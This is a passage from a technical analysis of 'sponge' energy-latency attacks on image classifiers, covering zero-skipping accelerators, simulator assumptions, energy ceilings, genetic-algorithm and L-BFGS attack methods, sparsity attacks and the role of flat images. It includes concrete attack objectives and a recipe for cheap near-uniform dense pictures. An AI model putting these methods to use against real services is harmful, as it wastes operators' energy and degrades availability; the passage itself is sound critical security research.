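SiLU(*x*) = *x* / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>)

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a number drawn from the standard bell curve is below *x*. For large positive inputs, both return almost the input itself, as ReLU does. For negative inputs, ReLU returns exactly 0, but the other two return small negative numbers. At −1, GELU gives about −0.159 and SiLU about −0.269. At −3, they give −0.004 and −0.142. A chip that looks for exact zeros finds hardly any, so ordinary inputs already cost nearly the maximum and an attacker has little to remove.

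Rounding can bring some zeros back. If a chip stores activations in steps of 0.05, the −0.004 becomes 0. A designer can also introduce zeros by treating every activation below some threshold as zero. Albericio and colleagues tried this on their image classifiers, choosing a threshold for each layer. The average speed-up rose from 1.37 to 1.52 with no loss of accuracy on their test pictures, and to 1.60 when they accepted a relative loss of up to 1 per cent. Researchers have since applied similar thresholds to language models. With these thresholds, ordinary inputs would again leave many zeros, as the fourth premise requires, and an attacker could try to push activations just above the threshold. Albericio and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved that their thresholds carry over to other inputs, and they didn't test them on hostile pictures.

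The third premise, on the share of energy, depends on what the hardware skips. In Eyeriss, the arithmetic units draw less than 10 per cent of the chip's power, while its local memories, shared buffer and internal wiring draw up to 45 per cent. A design that skipped only the multiplications would save little energy, and an attacker could remove only that small saving. The table shows whether the argument holds on each platform.

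| Platform | What a zero activation saves | Does a denser input cost more? |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeriss | Energy in the processing elements, DRAM traffic | Yes, mainly in energy |
| Cnvlutin | Multiplications, time | Yes |
| SCNN | Multiplications, time, memory traffic | Yes, but zero weights still save work |
| GPU with dense software, TPU | No operations | No, the hardware skips nothing |
| GPU with 2:4 sparse weights | No operations | No, the input can't change which weights are zero |
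| CPU or GPU with software for sparse activations | Whole columns of weights | Yes, though less when requests share a batch |
| Any of these with GELU or SiLU and no threshold | Almost nothing | Hardly, ordinary inputs have few zeros to lose |

Neuromorphic chips, which compute only when a signal arrives, and systems that adjust their numerical precision to the input need separate treatment.

Even a machine that skips no operations may use slightly more energy on a denser input. The activity *α* in the energy equation rises when more bits change, and fewer bits change in a multiplier that receives a run of zeros than in one that receives varied numbers. Power can therefore depend on the values even when the number of operations and the running time stay the same, and GPUs do draw different amounts of power for matrix multiplications of identical size. The equation doesn't show how much a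 sponge image could exploit this effect. It may contribute to the 1.5 per cent rise that Shumailov and colleagues measured on a CPU, but their GPU readings varied too much to reveal a difference of that size.

### The simulator behind most results

Shumailov and colleagues estimated the energy use of their sponge images with a simulator they wrote, rather than running the images on Eyeriss or another zero-skipping chip. The simulator follows a network's computation, counts the arithmetic operations and DRAM accesses, and multiplies each count by a fixed energy value. A floating-point multiplication is counted as 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and an access to a 32-bit value in DRAM as 1,950 picojoules. The engineer Mark Horowitz published both values in 2014 for 45-nanometre chips running at 0.9 volts.

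One DRAM access therefore uses as much energy as 527 multiplications. Memory doesn't always dominate energy use, though, because a network uses each value many times. In a layer with 64 filters of 3 × 3 weights, for instance, an activation away from the edges is used in 576 multiplications. In the simulator, these take 2,131 picojoules, slightly more than fetching the activation once. Compressing zeros in DRAM can thus save about as much energy as skipping multiplications by them.

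Unlike a power meter, the simulator gives the same figure every time for the same picture, so it can show a 1 per cent difference that would be lost in the fluctuations of a GPU reading. This makes it good for ranking pictures, but it is a much rougher guide to the energy a particular chip would use.

- It counts DRAM accesses and operations, but leaves out the movement of data within the chip. In Eyeriss, that accounts for a far larger share of chip power than the arithmetic.
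- It has no reliable model of time. Shumailov and colleagues report no running times for it, and it can't show whether a chip would leak static power for longer on a denser picture.
- It assumes what they call a "conservative memory flushing strategy", which presumably sends data out to DRAM more often than a well-designed accelerator would.
- Its prices are for an old manufacturing process and 32-bit numbers. Eyeriss and SCNN both multiply 16-bit numbers, and as Shumailov and colleagues note, lower precision also reduces the highest density that a network can reach.

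The simulated share of energy that depends on zeros reflects an assumption about data reuse as well as the network, and that assumption could make a large difference. On AlexNet, Eyeriss needs only one 16-bit DRAM access for about every 345 multiplications. If a 16-bit access uses half as much energy as a 32-bit one, the simulator's energy values give 2.8 picojoules of DRAM energy per multiplication, compared with 3.7 for the multiplication itself. A chip that accessed DRAM more often would use more energy on memory, and compression could save more of it if the additional traffic consisted of activations.

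### The most that removing zeros can cost

For each type of picture, Shumailov and colleagues report the ratio of simulated energy with savings on zeros to simulated energy without them. At a ratio of 1, the optimisations save nothing, so the ratio for ordinary pictures is enough to work out how much an attacker could raise energy use in the simulator.

Let *E*<sub>0</sub> be the energy that a network needs when the chip skips nothing. This is the same for every picture. With savings, a picture that has energy ratio *r* uses *r* × *E*<sub>0</sub>. If an attacker replaces an ordinary picture with a denser one, the energy changes by the factor

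(*r*<sub>new</sub> × *E*<sub>0</sub>) / (*r*<sub>old</sub> × *E*<sub>0</sub>) = *r*<sub>new</sub> / *r*<sub>old</sub>

Since *r*<sub>new</sub> can't exceed 1, the factor is at most 1/*r*<sub>old</sub>. For ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer classifier, the ratio for ordinary pictures is 0.871, so the factor is at most 1/0.871 = 1.148. That would raise the simulated energy from 51.7 to 59.4 millijoules.

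This is lower than it would be if only ReLU outputs counted, because a network also computes many numbers that have not passed through a ReLU, and these are rarely exactly zero. About 40 per cent of the ReLU outputs are zero, which alone would give a ceiling of 1/0.596, or an increase of 68 per cent. Across the whole of ResNet-18, 86.9 per cent of the values are non-zero for ordinary pictures. The fourth premise holds only weakly here, since there are few zeros to lose.

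Even 14.8 per cent cannot be reached, because some values are zero for every possible picture. Shumailov and colleagues identified these values with interval bound propagation. This method starts from the full range that each pixel may take and calculates, layer by layer, a lower and an upper bound for every value in the network. If both bounds are zero, the value is always zero. For ResNet-18, these zeros limit the overall density to 98.1 per cent.

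To turn this limit on density into a limit on energy, one can assume that the saving shrinks in proportion to the number of zeros. If *d* is the overall density for ordinary pictures and *d*<sub>max</sub> the highest possible density, the highest possible energy ratio is

*r*<sub>max</sub> = 1 − (1 − *r*<sub>old</sub>) × (1 − *d*<sub>max</sub>) / (1 − *d*)

The assumption fits the simulator's results well. The same formula predicts the energy ratios of all seven classifiers to within 0.002 from the densities that Shumailov and colleagues report for one set of sponge images. The table gives both ceilings, and its last column shows *r*<sub>max</sub>/*r*<sub>old</sub> as an increase.

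| Network | Energy ratio, ordinary pictures | Ceiling if all zeros could go | Highest possible density | Ceiling at that density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.871 | 14.8% | 0.981 | 12.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.842 | 18.8% | 0.998 | 18.5% |
| ResNet-101 | 0.839 | 19.2% | 0.994 | 18.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.755 | 32.5% | 0.829 | 4.1% |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.711 | 40.6% | 0.811 | 9.8% |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.747 | 33.9% | 0.863 | 12.7% |
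| MobileNet v2 | 0.821 | 21.8% | 0.996 | 21.1% |

The correction matters most for the DenseNets, a family of classifiers in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones. They save the most energy on zeros, so their uncorrected ceilings are the highest, but between 14 and 19 per cent of their values are zero whatever the picture. For DenseNet-121, accounting for these zeros lowers the ceiling from 32.5 to 4.1 per cent. The corrected ceilings may still be too high, because interval bound propagation considers each value separately and there may be no single picture that makes all the remaining values non-zero at once.

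The same reasoning gives a rough upper limit on the increase in time. If a network runs 1.37 times as fast on Cnvlutin as on DaDianNao, a picture that left no zeros would take about 1.37 times as long on Cnvlutin as an ordinary one. For the network that gained most from Cnvlutin, the factor would be 1.55. These limits are higher than most of those in the table, but they apply to time, on a different design and with older networks.

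Both calculations assume that a chip built to skip zeros is no worse than a dense chip when there are none, but real designs have overheads. When Parashar and colleagues made all weights and activations non-zero, SCNN ran at only 79 per cent of the dense chip's speed and used notably more energy. It became faster only once the share of non-zero values in both the weights and the activations fell to about 85 per cent. On Eyeriss, as calculated above, an input without zeros would make the activations a third larger compressed than uncompressed. On such hardware, the increase in energy could exceed 1/*r*<sub>old</sub>.

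A denser picture might also overflow the memory on the chip. Parashar and colleagues gave SCNN just enough memory to hold the compressed activations of AlexNet and GoogLeNet, another image classifier. In a larger network, some layers did not fit, and moving their activations to and from DRAM raised the energy for those layers by 5 to 62 per cent, with an average of 18. An input that made a layer's activations too large for the memory could therefore cause a sudden jump in energy, which a calculation that assumes proportional savings would miss. An attacker could not reproduce the whole slowdown from the test at full density, because that test also removed the zeros among the weights, which an input cannot change.

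## Denser activations in image classifiers

The ceilings of 4 to 21 per cent in the earlier table could be reached only if a single picture removed every removable zero. To find out how close an attacker can get, Shumailov and colleagues searched for pictures that produce dense activations in seven classifiers from TorchVision, a library of ready-made networks. The classifiers sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection. Because their input and output sizes are fixed, the attacker can change only the activation density.

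### Two ways to make a picture denser

One method adapts the genetic algorithm that bred the sponge texts, starting from a pool of random pictures. To combine two parents, *A* and *B*, the program draws a random mask with a one or a zero for each pixel:

child = mask × *A* + (1 − mask) × *B*

If four pixels have the brightness values 10, 20, 30, 40 in *A* and 50, 60, 70, 80 in *B*, the mask 1, 0, 0, 1 produces a child with the values 10, 60, 70, 40. The program then changes some pixels at random.

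At first the program applied these changes to all the pixels, and two dense parents often had a child that produced about as many zero activations as pure noise. Shumailov and colleagues suspect that the changes diluted the features by which the network recognises classes. Changing only 1 per cent of the pixels, or about 500 in a 224 × 224 picture, worked better. They also found that density depends on the class and that the network assigned all random pictures to the same class, so the program tried to preserve good pictures from at least 20 classes. Adding rotation, transposition and rescaling to the mutations made no significant difference.

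The other method requires white-box access. It uses L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm that calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect an objective and uses its recent steps to choose the next one. The objective to minimise is

−Σ<sub>*l*</sub> ‖*a*<sub>*l*</sub>‖<sub>2</sub>

where *a*<sub>*l*</sub> is the list of activations in layer *l*, and ‖*a*<sub>*l*</sub>‖<sub>2</sub> is the square root of the sum of their squares. Because of the minus sign, minimising it makes the activations as large as possible across all layers together.

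This sum is only a proxy for energy, which depends on how many activations are non-zero, not on how large they are. A layer with activations 10, 0, 0, 0 contributes 10 to the sum, while one with 1, 1, 1, 1 contributes only 2, even though a zero-skipping chip must do four times as many multiplications for the second. The algorithm can therefore improve its objective just by strengthening units that were already active.

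### Simulated energy on seven networks

The table gives the simulated energy for an average ImageNet photograph and the change from it for noise and both kinds of sponge picture. The percentages are calculated from the energies that Shumailov and colleagues report. The last column repeats the ceiling at the highest possible density.

| Network | Photographs | Random noise | Genetic algorithm | L-BFGS | Ceiling |
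|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 51.7 mJ | −4.0% | +0.1% | +3.1% | +12.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 160.6 mJ | −3.0% | +0.2% | +2.6% | +18.5% |
| ResNet-101 | 253.0 mJ | −1.6% | +0.5% | +2.2% | +18.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 147.2 mJ | −2.0% | +1.6% | +3.6% | +4.1% |
| DenseNet-161 | 282.3 mJ | −1.1% | +1.7% | +2.2% | +9.8% |
| DenseNet-201 | 234.9 mJ | −0.5% | +2.1% | +1.2% | +12.7% |
| MobileNet v2 | 85.1 mJ | −5.0% | −0.7% | +2.9% | +21.1% |

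L-BFGS did better on six of the seven networks. On ResNet-18 it raised the energy from 51.745 to 53.359 millijoules and the energy ratio from 0.871 to 0.899, so the optimisations saved about 10 per cent of the energy instead of 13. The share of ReLU outputs that were zero fell from 40.4 to 31.5 per cent.

The genetic algorithm's pictures took only slightly more energy to classify than ordinary photographs on the ResNets, and slightly less on MobileNet. On ResNet-18 they averaged 0.07 millijoules more than the photographs, which themselves varied by about 0.5 millijoules around their mean, so an ordinary photograph would sometimes take more energy than one of the algorithm's pictures.

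Energy use varies little between photographs on any of these networks. Shumailov and colleagues report a spread always below 1 per cent of the mean, compared with between a fifth and a third for the sentences they gave to the translation models. An attacker using L-BFGS widens the spread for photographs only modestly.

The attack nearly reached the ceiling only on DenseNet-121. The L-BFGS pictures had an overall density of 0.826, and interval bound propagation, which finds values that are zero for every possible picture, gives a maximum of 0.829, so a better search could add almost nothing. On the other networks, the better attack achieved a quarter of the ceiling or less. The search may be weak on those networks, or no single picture may come close to the ceiling.

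Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, give two reasons why it is hard to get closer to full density. The filters in a layer respond to different patterns, so an image that activates all of them everywhere is hard to find. The input's influence also weakens with depth. Shumailov and colleagues likewise saw more of the added density in the first few layers.

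Müller and Quiring also re-implemented both attacks on the same seven networks, and their genetic algorithm worked considerably better and more consistently than the original. Its pictures produced denser activations after the ReLUs than the average photograph on every network, by 0.05 to 0.08, and denser activations than the L-BFGS pictures on five. On MobileNet its pictures reached a density of 0.672, compared with 0.621 for photographs, whereas Shumailov and colleagues had reported 0.645 for their genetic pictures and 0.646 for photographs. The original failure on MobileNet was therefore probably due to how that search ran, not to a limit of the method. Müller and Quiring did not simulate energy, but if it rose with density as in the original results, their genetic pictures would use only about 3 to 5 per cent more than photographs.

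Making such a picture takes a lot of computation. In the re-implementation, a single picture took between 25 and 106 minutes with the genetic algorithm, depending on the network, and between 23 and 136 minutes with L-BFGS. The L-BFGS pictures for ResNet-18 took 27.5 minutes each. If the machine drew 100 watts (an invented figure), the attacker used 165,000 joules to make each one, while in the original simulation such a picture adds 0.0016 joules each time the victim classifies it. The victim would have to classify it about 100 million times before the extra energy matched what the attacker had used. Müller and Quiring later found methods that need much less computation, based on the tendency of flat, evenly coloured pictures to produce dense activations.

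### Noise, expensive classes and transfer

The seven image networks used 0.5 to 5 per cent less energy on random noise than on photographs. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that noise contains few of the features a network has learned to recognise, so fewer units respond. On ResNet-18, 48 per cent of the ReLU outputs were non-zero for noise and 60 per cent for photographs. Text models, by contrast, use more energy on a random string than on an ordinary sentence, because the string breaks into many tokens.

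The measured increase in energy use depends on the baseline. On MobileNet, the L-BFGS images used 2.9 per cent more energy than photographs but 8.3 per cent more than noise. In the 2020 version of their paper, Shumailov and colleagues claimed an increase of up to 8 per cent for vision in the introduction but reported 1 to 3 per cent over photographs in the results. The larger figure probably uses noise as the baseline. The comparison with photographs is the relevant one for operators, who do not plan the capacity of an image service around noise.

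Some unmodified photographs take more energy to process than others. Shumailov and colleagues measured activation density for 50,000 ImageNet photographs and found that the densest and the sparsest clustered in a few classes. On ResNet-18, the densest classes were "greenhouse" and "howler monkey", and the sparsest were "wing" and "spotlight". The result for "wing" seems inconsistent with the later finding about flat pictures, since photographs of aircraft wings often show a lot of plain sky. The densest classes on ResNet-18 tended to be dense on other networks too, particularly within the ResNet and DenseNet families.

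Networks also tend to agree on which individual photographs produce denser activations. Müller and Quiring ranked the ImageNet validation photographs by activation density on each network and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of photograph pairs that two networks order the same way minus the share they order differently. The average τ was 0.636, so, ignoring ties, two networks agreed on about 82 per cent of pairs on average.

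An attacker could therefore use one network to find photographs that produce dense activations, then send them to another network, without optimising anything. These photographs would also attract less suspicion than synthetic pictures. Shumailov and colleagues found it hard to make sponge pictures that outperformed all natural photographs on the ResNets, so a well-chosen photograph may work as well there as a picture that took an hour to compute. They found it easier to outperform natural photographs on the DenseNets.

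Synthetic pictures transferred less reliably. Shumailov and colleagues built L-BFGS pictures on each of eight networks (the seven above and GoogLeNet) and tested them on all eight. Within the ResNet and DenseNet families, transferred pictures typically raised the overall density by up to 0.02 compared with photographs. An increase of 0.01 means roughly 1 per cent more simulated energy on a ResNet. But pictures from all seven other networks lowered the density on MobileNet by 0.01, and pictures built on MobileNet raised it on only one other network, DenseNet-201. The density on GoogLeNet hardly changed, even with its own pictures.

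All the transferred pictures produced denser activations than noise did, by 0.01 to 0.05. Shumailov and colleagues take this as evidence that the pictures contain features to which many networks respond. This seems reasonable, but it is weak evidence that the pictures would help a blind attacker, because ordinary photographs also produce denser activations than noise on average.

### Looking for the effect on real processors

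A difference of 1 to 3 per cent is hard to measure on an actual machine. While the genetic algorithm was attacking ResNet-18, the GPU repeatedly sped up, grew hot and switched to a slower performance mode to cool down (NVIDIA's documentation lists 15 modes). Energy and time per picture rose and fell with these cycles, so a change in the readings could reflect the GPU's temperature as easily as the density of the activations.

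Shumailov and colleagues therefore compared photographs, noise and sponge pictures statistically. They ran the pictures through MobileNet on a CPU in random order, so that caching, prediction and other processor optimisations would affect all three kinds equally. They first processed about 30,000 pictures, until the machine's temperature had settled and its caches were full. They then applied a Mann–Whitney test to the energy readings for each pair of picture types.

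This test uses only the order of the readings. It pairs every reading from one group with every reading from the other and counts how often the first is higher. Suppose three sponge pictures gave the readings 5, 7 and 8, and three photographs gave 3, 4 and 6. The sponge reading is higher in eight of the nine pairs. If the two kinds of picture used the same energy, the count would on average be half the pairs, and the test gives the probability that chance would produce a count at least as far from half as the observed one. A few extreme readings have little influence on the result, which is useful when the processor sometimes does other work.

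All three kinds of picture differed in energy use, with a reported p-value that rounded to 0.000. Showing the difference took about 100 readings of each kind once the temperature had settled, and about three times as many when it had not. Shumailov and colleagues reported that sponge pictures used 1.5 per cent more energy on the CPU and more than 7 per cent more in the simulator.

Shumailov and colleagues don't give the baseline for either figure. The second doesn't match their table, where the better attack on MobileNet adds 2.9 per cent over photographs, but it does fit the 8.3 per cent increase over noise. If the 1.5 per cent on the CPU is also relative to noise, and noise uses less energy than photographs there too, the increase over photographs is less than 1.5 per cent.

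They also do not explain why a CPU should use more energy on denser pictures. As suggested earlier, the cause may be that power can depend on how many bits change, even when the processor skips nothing. Bhalachandra and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, multiplied matrices of 16,384 rows and columns on an NVIDIA A100 GPU. The GPU drew 67 per cent more power with matrices of random values than with matrices filled with a fixed value, and ran about 4 per cent slower. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites 2024 measurements by Gregersen and colleagues, in which changing the values altered GPU power by nearly 40 per cent while the running time stayed the same to within microseconds.

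These effects are far larger than 1.5 per cent, but they don't imply that denser activations always use more power. Bhalachandra and colleagues found that power depends less on the values than on how much they change from one row or column to the next. A checkerboard pattern in which half the entries were zero drew close to the GPU's maximum design power, because neighbouring entries always differed. On a processor that doesn't skip zeros, replacing scattered zeros with small, similar numbers might even reduce the power. Testing this would require running sponge pictures on such a processor.

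The 2021 paper is inconsistent about whether Shumailov and colleagues measured an increase in energy use from sponge pictures on a GPU. In the main text, they write that the differences are too small to observe reliably on GPUs, but that the appendix shows statistically different GPU readings for normal and sponge pictures. In the appendix, they write that they could not evaluate the GPU readings because the standard deviation was over 15 per cent and grew with temperature. The appendix gives test results only for the CPU, so "GPU" in the main text may be a mistake for "CPU". Either way, the paper contains no evidence that sponge pictures measurably increase energy use on a GPU.

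A standard deviation of 15 per cent doesn't rule out such a measurement. If the true difference were 1.5 per cent and the errors were independent, about 1,700 readings of each kind would give a 90 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent threshold. But GPU errors are not independent, because a hot spell affects many readings in a row. Shuffling helps, as it did on the CPU, but the experiment would also need long runs and careful temperature control.

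The evidence on running time is even weaker. The 2020 version listed GPU times for three networks, but the 2021 version leaves them out. Shumailov and colleagues reported 0.011 seconds on ResNet-50 for sponge pictures made with L-BFGS and 0.017 seconds for photographs, so the sponge pictures took less time to process. The times were equal on DenseNet-121 and MobileNet. The 2021 abstract still mentions an observed increase in latency on vision tasks, but the only running times for a classifier in that version come from the ResNet-18 run in which the GPU kept changing modes.

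Even the CPU result shows only that a difference exists. With enough readings, a Mann–Whitney test will detect a difference far too small to matter. If the classifier used all the power, a battery that lasted ten hours on ordinary pictures would last about nine minutes less on pictures that need 1.5 per cent more energy. An operator would find that loss hard to notice, and it is too small to count as a denial of service.

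### The sparsity attack

Krithivasan and colleagues reported much larger effects from the same basic idea, which they call an adversarial sparsity attack. They start from a real picture and change it so that the network gives the same label but has fewer zeros to skip. Their objective, which the program minimises, is

*L*(*x*) = −(1/*k*) × Σ<sub>*l*</sub> *W*<sub>*l*</sub> × Σ<sub>*i*</sub> tanh(*β* × *a*<sub>*l,i*</sub>) + *c* × *L*<sub>label</sub>(*x*)

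Here *k* is the number of units in the network, and *a*<sub>*l,i*</sub> is activation *i* entering layer *l*. Tanh is 0 at 0 and approaches 1 as its input grows. With *β* = 20, an activation of 0.1 scores 0.96, so the inner sum roughly counts the non-zero activations. The layer with the activations 10, 0, 0, 0 would score 1, and the one with 1, 1, 1, 1 would score 4, in proportion to the work on a zero-skipping chip. The weight *W*<sub>*l*</sub> prioritizes layers that take the most time or energy on the target hardware.

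The last term penalises any move away from the label that the network gave the original picture, and *c* sets the weight of this penalty. The program takes 75 to 100 small steps that reduce the objective, keeping every pixel within its permitted range. Keeping the label barely weakened the attack. On a network that classifies handwritten digits, an attack with *c* = 0 divided the sparsity by 1.85, but accuracy fell by 70 per cent. With *c* = 0.3, it still divided the sparsity by 1.83 and accuracy did not fall. This is possible because the attack pushes many values just above zero, where they require a multiplication but hardly influence the result.

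Krithivasan and colleagues tested four networks: one for handwritten digits, two for small colour photographs, and VGG16, an older ImageNet classifier. The constrained attack kept the change to each picture below a fixed size so that a person would not notice it. The unconstrained attack allowed changes of any size, which might be acceptable where nobody looks at the pictures. The table gives the range over the four networks on the Cnvlutin accelerator, with the average in brackets.

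| | Constrained | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|
| Activation sparsity divided by | 1.16–1.52 (1.25) | 1.55–1.82 (1.70) |
| Running time multiplied by | 1.12–1.43 (1.19) | 1.37–1.59 (1.48) |
| Energy-delay product multiplied by | 1.18–1.67 (1.32) | 1.51–1.99 (1.79) |

The last row overstates the increase in energy because the energy-delay product multiplies energy by running time. Dividing its averages by the averages for running time gives an energy increase of about 11 per cent for the constrained attack and 21 per cent for the unconstrained one.

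Krithivasan and colleagues put the average sparsity of VGG16 at 45 to 50 per cent and report that the attack divided it by 1.79. Starting from 47.5 per cent, that leaves 26.5 per cent zeros, so the share of non-zero activations rises from 52.5 to 73.5 per cent. The chip then has to do 1.4 times as many multiplications, and the simulated running time rose by nearly the same factor. In their example, a self-driving car with 600 milliseconds to react could process 21 frames in that time instead of nearly 30.

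The lowest sparsity among the attacked images was 1.58 to 1.78 times lower than the lowest among the clean ones, so designing for the clean image that uses the most energy would not be enough to handle the attack.

These results differ from the 1 to 3 per cent reported by Shumailov and colleagues partly because the two groups measured the effect differently. On ResNet-18, the L-BFGS images reduced the zeros among ReLU outputs from 40.4 to 31.5 per cent, a 1.28-fold reduction in sparsity that slightly exceeds the 1.25-fold average for the constrained sparsity attack. Yet Shumailov and colleagues report 3 per cent more energy, while Krithivasan and colleagues report 19 per cent more time. In the simulator of Shumailov and colleagues, most of the energy for a ResNet does not depend on zeros, and many of the values it counts never pass through a ReLU. In the networks that Krithivasan and colleagues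 chose, nearly every layer after the first receives ReLU outputs, and Cnvlutin's running time depends directly on how many of these are non-zero.

Differences in the attacks and the networks probably explain the rest of the gap. On the other six networks that Shumailov and colleagues tested, the better attack divided the sparsity by only 1.05 to 1.15, compared with 1.70 for the unconstrained sparsity attack. Counting non-zero activations is probably a better objective than measuring their size, but nobody has compared the two on the same network, so it is unclear how much of the difference this explains.

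Krithivasan and colleagues also built a black-box version of the attack. They made images that caused dense activations in a substitute network and sent them to the target, where the loss of sparsity was only 10 to 12 per cent smaller than in a direct attack. But the target's accuracy on these images fell by nearly 60 per cent. A second stage restored the original labels by repeatedly querying the target and adjusting each image, which changed the sparsity by no more than 2 per cent. The resulting images multiplied running time by 1.24 to 1.5. An attacker who doesn't mind wrong labels can skip the second stage, which needs the target's confidence scores and many queries, and which raised the time to make one VGG16 image from 20 minutes to 78.

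All of these figures come from simulations. Krithivasan and colleagues wrote their own simulator of Cnvlutin from its published description and checked it against the published speed and energy. They also tested the white-box attack on a simulated general-purpose processor with SparCE, a proposed extension that lets it skip instructions made redundant by zeros. The attack increased that processor's running time by only 4 to 14 per cent. Such a processor spends much of its time on loop counters and memory addresses, which the zeros in a picture's activations don't affect, so the zeros save it less time on ordinary pictures and having fewer of them slows it less.

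## Why flat images produce fewer zeros

Müller and Quiring noticed that the pictures produced by the genetic algorithm and L-BFGS consist mostly of flat areas of a single colour, as do the ImageNet photographs with the densest activations. To measure flatness, they slid a small window over each picture, calculated the standard deviation of the pixel values inside it, and averaged the results over all positions. A photograph of a plain wall would score close to zero, and one of a gravel path much higher. They compared 1,000 random ImageNet photographs and 100 sponge pictures from each method on ResNet-18, and found that flatter pictures tended to have denser activations.

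### From flat colour to positive activations

Nearly all the exact zeros in these classifiers come from ReLU, so an image can produce fewer zeros only by changing the values that reach the ReLUs. Those values are usually the outputs of a convolution, rescaled and shifted by batch normalisation.

1. In the convolution, a filter multiplies a small patch of its input by its weights and adds up the products. Many filters respond to contrast. One with the weights −1, 0, 1 gives 7 for the brightness values 2, 5, 9 but 0 for 5, 5, 5. Over a flat area, such a filter gives values close to zero everywhere. Over a detailed area, its values spread widely in both directions.
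2. Batch normalisation then rescales and shifts all the values from one filter, which together form a channel. Training fixes the scale and the shift for each channel, and they stay the same for every picture.
3. ReLU sets whatever is still negative to zero.

Suppose a channel has a scale of 1 and a shift of +0.4. Values of −0.1, 0 and 0.1 from a flat area become 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and ReLU leaves all three unchanged. Values of −1, 0 and 1 from a detailed area become −0.6, 0.4 and 1.4, and ReLU sets the first to zero. The flat image produces fewer zeros because its values are so close together that a small positive shift makes them all positive.

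A shift of −0.4 would have the opposite effect, setting every value in the flat area to zero. The explanation therefore works only if upward shifts are more common than downward ones in trained networks.

### The threshold in each channel

Müller and Quiring checked this by calculating how large a value must be to come out of batch normalisation positive. For an input *x*, the operation gives

bn(*x*) = *γ* × (*x* − *μ*) / √(*σ*² + *ε*) + *β*

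where *μ* and *σ*² are the channel's average and variance as estimated during training, *γ* and *β* are a scale and a shift that the network has learned, and *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Setting the result to zero and solving for *x* gives the threshold

*θ* = *μ* − *β* × √(*σ*² + *ε*) / *γ*

ReLU sets every value below *θ* to zero if *γ* is positive, and every value above *θ* to zero if *γ* is negative. With *μ* = 0, *σ* = 1, *γ* = 1 and *β* = 0.4, the threshold *θ* is −0.4, as in the example above.

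One can illustrate the effect of a narrow distribution by assuming that the values in a channel follow a bell curve centred on zero. If the standard deviation is 0.1, more than 99.9 per cent of the values remain nonzero with a threshold of −0.4, because the threshold is four standard deviations below the centre. If the standard deviation is 1, about 66 per cent do. With a threshold of +0.4, almost all the values in the narrow channel become zero, while about 34 per cent of those in the wide channel remain nonzero.

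A layer contains both kinds of channel. Suppose 70 per cent of its channels have a threshold of −0.4 and the rest +0.4. A flat picture then leaves about 70 per cent of the activations non-zero, and a detailed one leaves 0.7 × 66 + 0.3 × 34, or about 56 per cent. With an even split, both pictures would leave the same share non-zero, and if fewer than half the thresholds were negative, the flat picture would leave fewer.

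Müller and Quiring calculated the thresholds for the first ten pairs of batch normalisation and ReLU in several networks and found that they were more often negative, for instance in the ResNets. Most of the other layers are convolutions and pooling, which summarises neighbouring values, so the distributions stay mostly narrow through the network and the same thing happens at later ReLUs. ResNets also have skip connections, which add the output of an earlier ReLU to that of a later batch normalisation. Except in a few places where the network shrinks its activation maps, these connections can add only zero or a positive number, so they can only increase density.

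To test the explanation, the researchers examined the values inside ResNet-18 as it processed 100 sponge pictures, 100 pictures of random noise and the 100 ImageNet photographs with the lowest density. Before batch normalisation, the sponge pictures gave narrower distributions with averages closer to zero. Batch normalisation then raised the share of positive values more for the sponge pictures than for the others. These results support each step of the argument, but the pictures were already known to be dense or sparse and may differ in more than flatness, so making flat pictures on purpose is a better test.

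The explanation also casts doubt on the suggestion by Shumailov and colleagues that noise produces sparse activations because it contains few familiar features. A blank picture contains even fewer, yet its activations are among the densest. Unlike a blank picture, noise has strong contrast everywhere, which spreads the values in each channel widely. In the illustrative calculation, the share of values that remain non-zero moves towards one half as the spread grows, whatever the threshold. Across the seven classifiers, noise left an average of 48 per cent of activations non-zero, with individual networks ranging from 40 to 56 per cent.

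### Dense pictures without optimisation

If flatness accounts for most of the effect, an attacker doesn't need to optimise anything. Müller and Quiring proposed two shortcuts.

The simpler method is to run ordinary photographs through a network and keep those with the highest density of nonzero activations. The top 100 were selected from the 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set.

The other method is to generate nearly uniform pictures. The program draws every pixel value at random from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2/255 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1. That is about two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, so a person would see a blank picture. Larger deviations gave lower density on all seven networks. The average brightness made little difference, and a quick search gave 0 for four networks, 0.1 for ResNet-18, and 0.3 for DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201.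 With a deviation of zero, the attacker would have only one picture for each brightness, and an operator could easily spot the repeated input.

The table gives the share of ReLU outputs that were not zero. Both older attacks are re-implementations by the same researchers.

| Network | Noise | Average photograph | Genetic algorithm | L-BFGS | 100 densest photographs | Near-uniform pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
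| ResNet-18 | 0.495 | 0.592 | 0.668 | 0.672 | 0.680 | 0.710 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.440 | 0.517 | 0.593 | 0.571 | 0.575 | 0.600 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.473 | 0.506 | 0.584 | 0.551 | 0.555 | 0.580 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.497 | 0.511 | 0.581 | 0.576 | 0.551 | 0.578 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.395 | 0.397 | 0.467 | 0.464 | 0.437 | 0.462 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.486 | 0.478 | 0.551 | 0.556 | 0.513 | 0.530 |
| MobileNet v2 | 0.564 | 0.621 | 0.672 | 0.651 | 0.669 | 0.684 |

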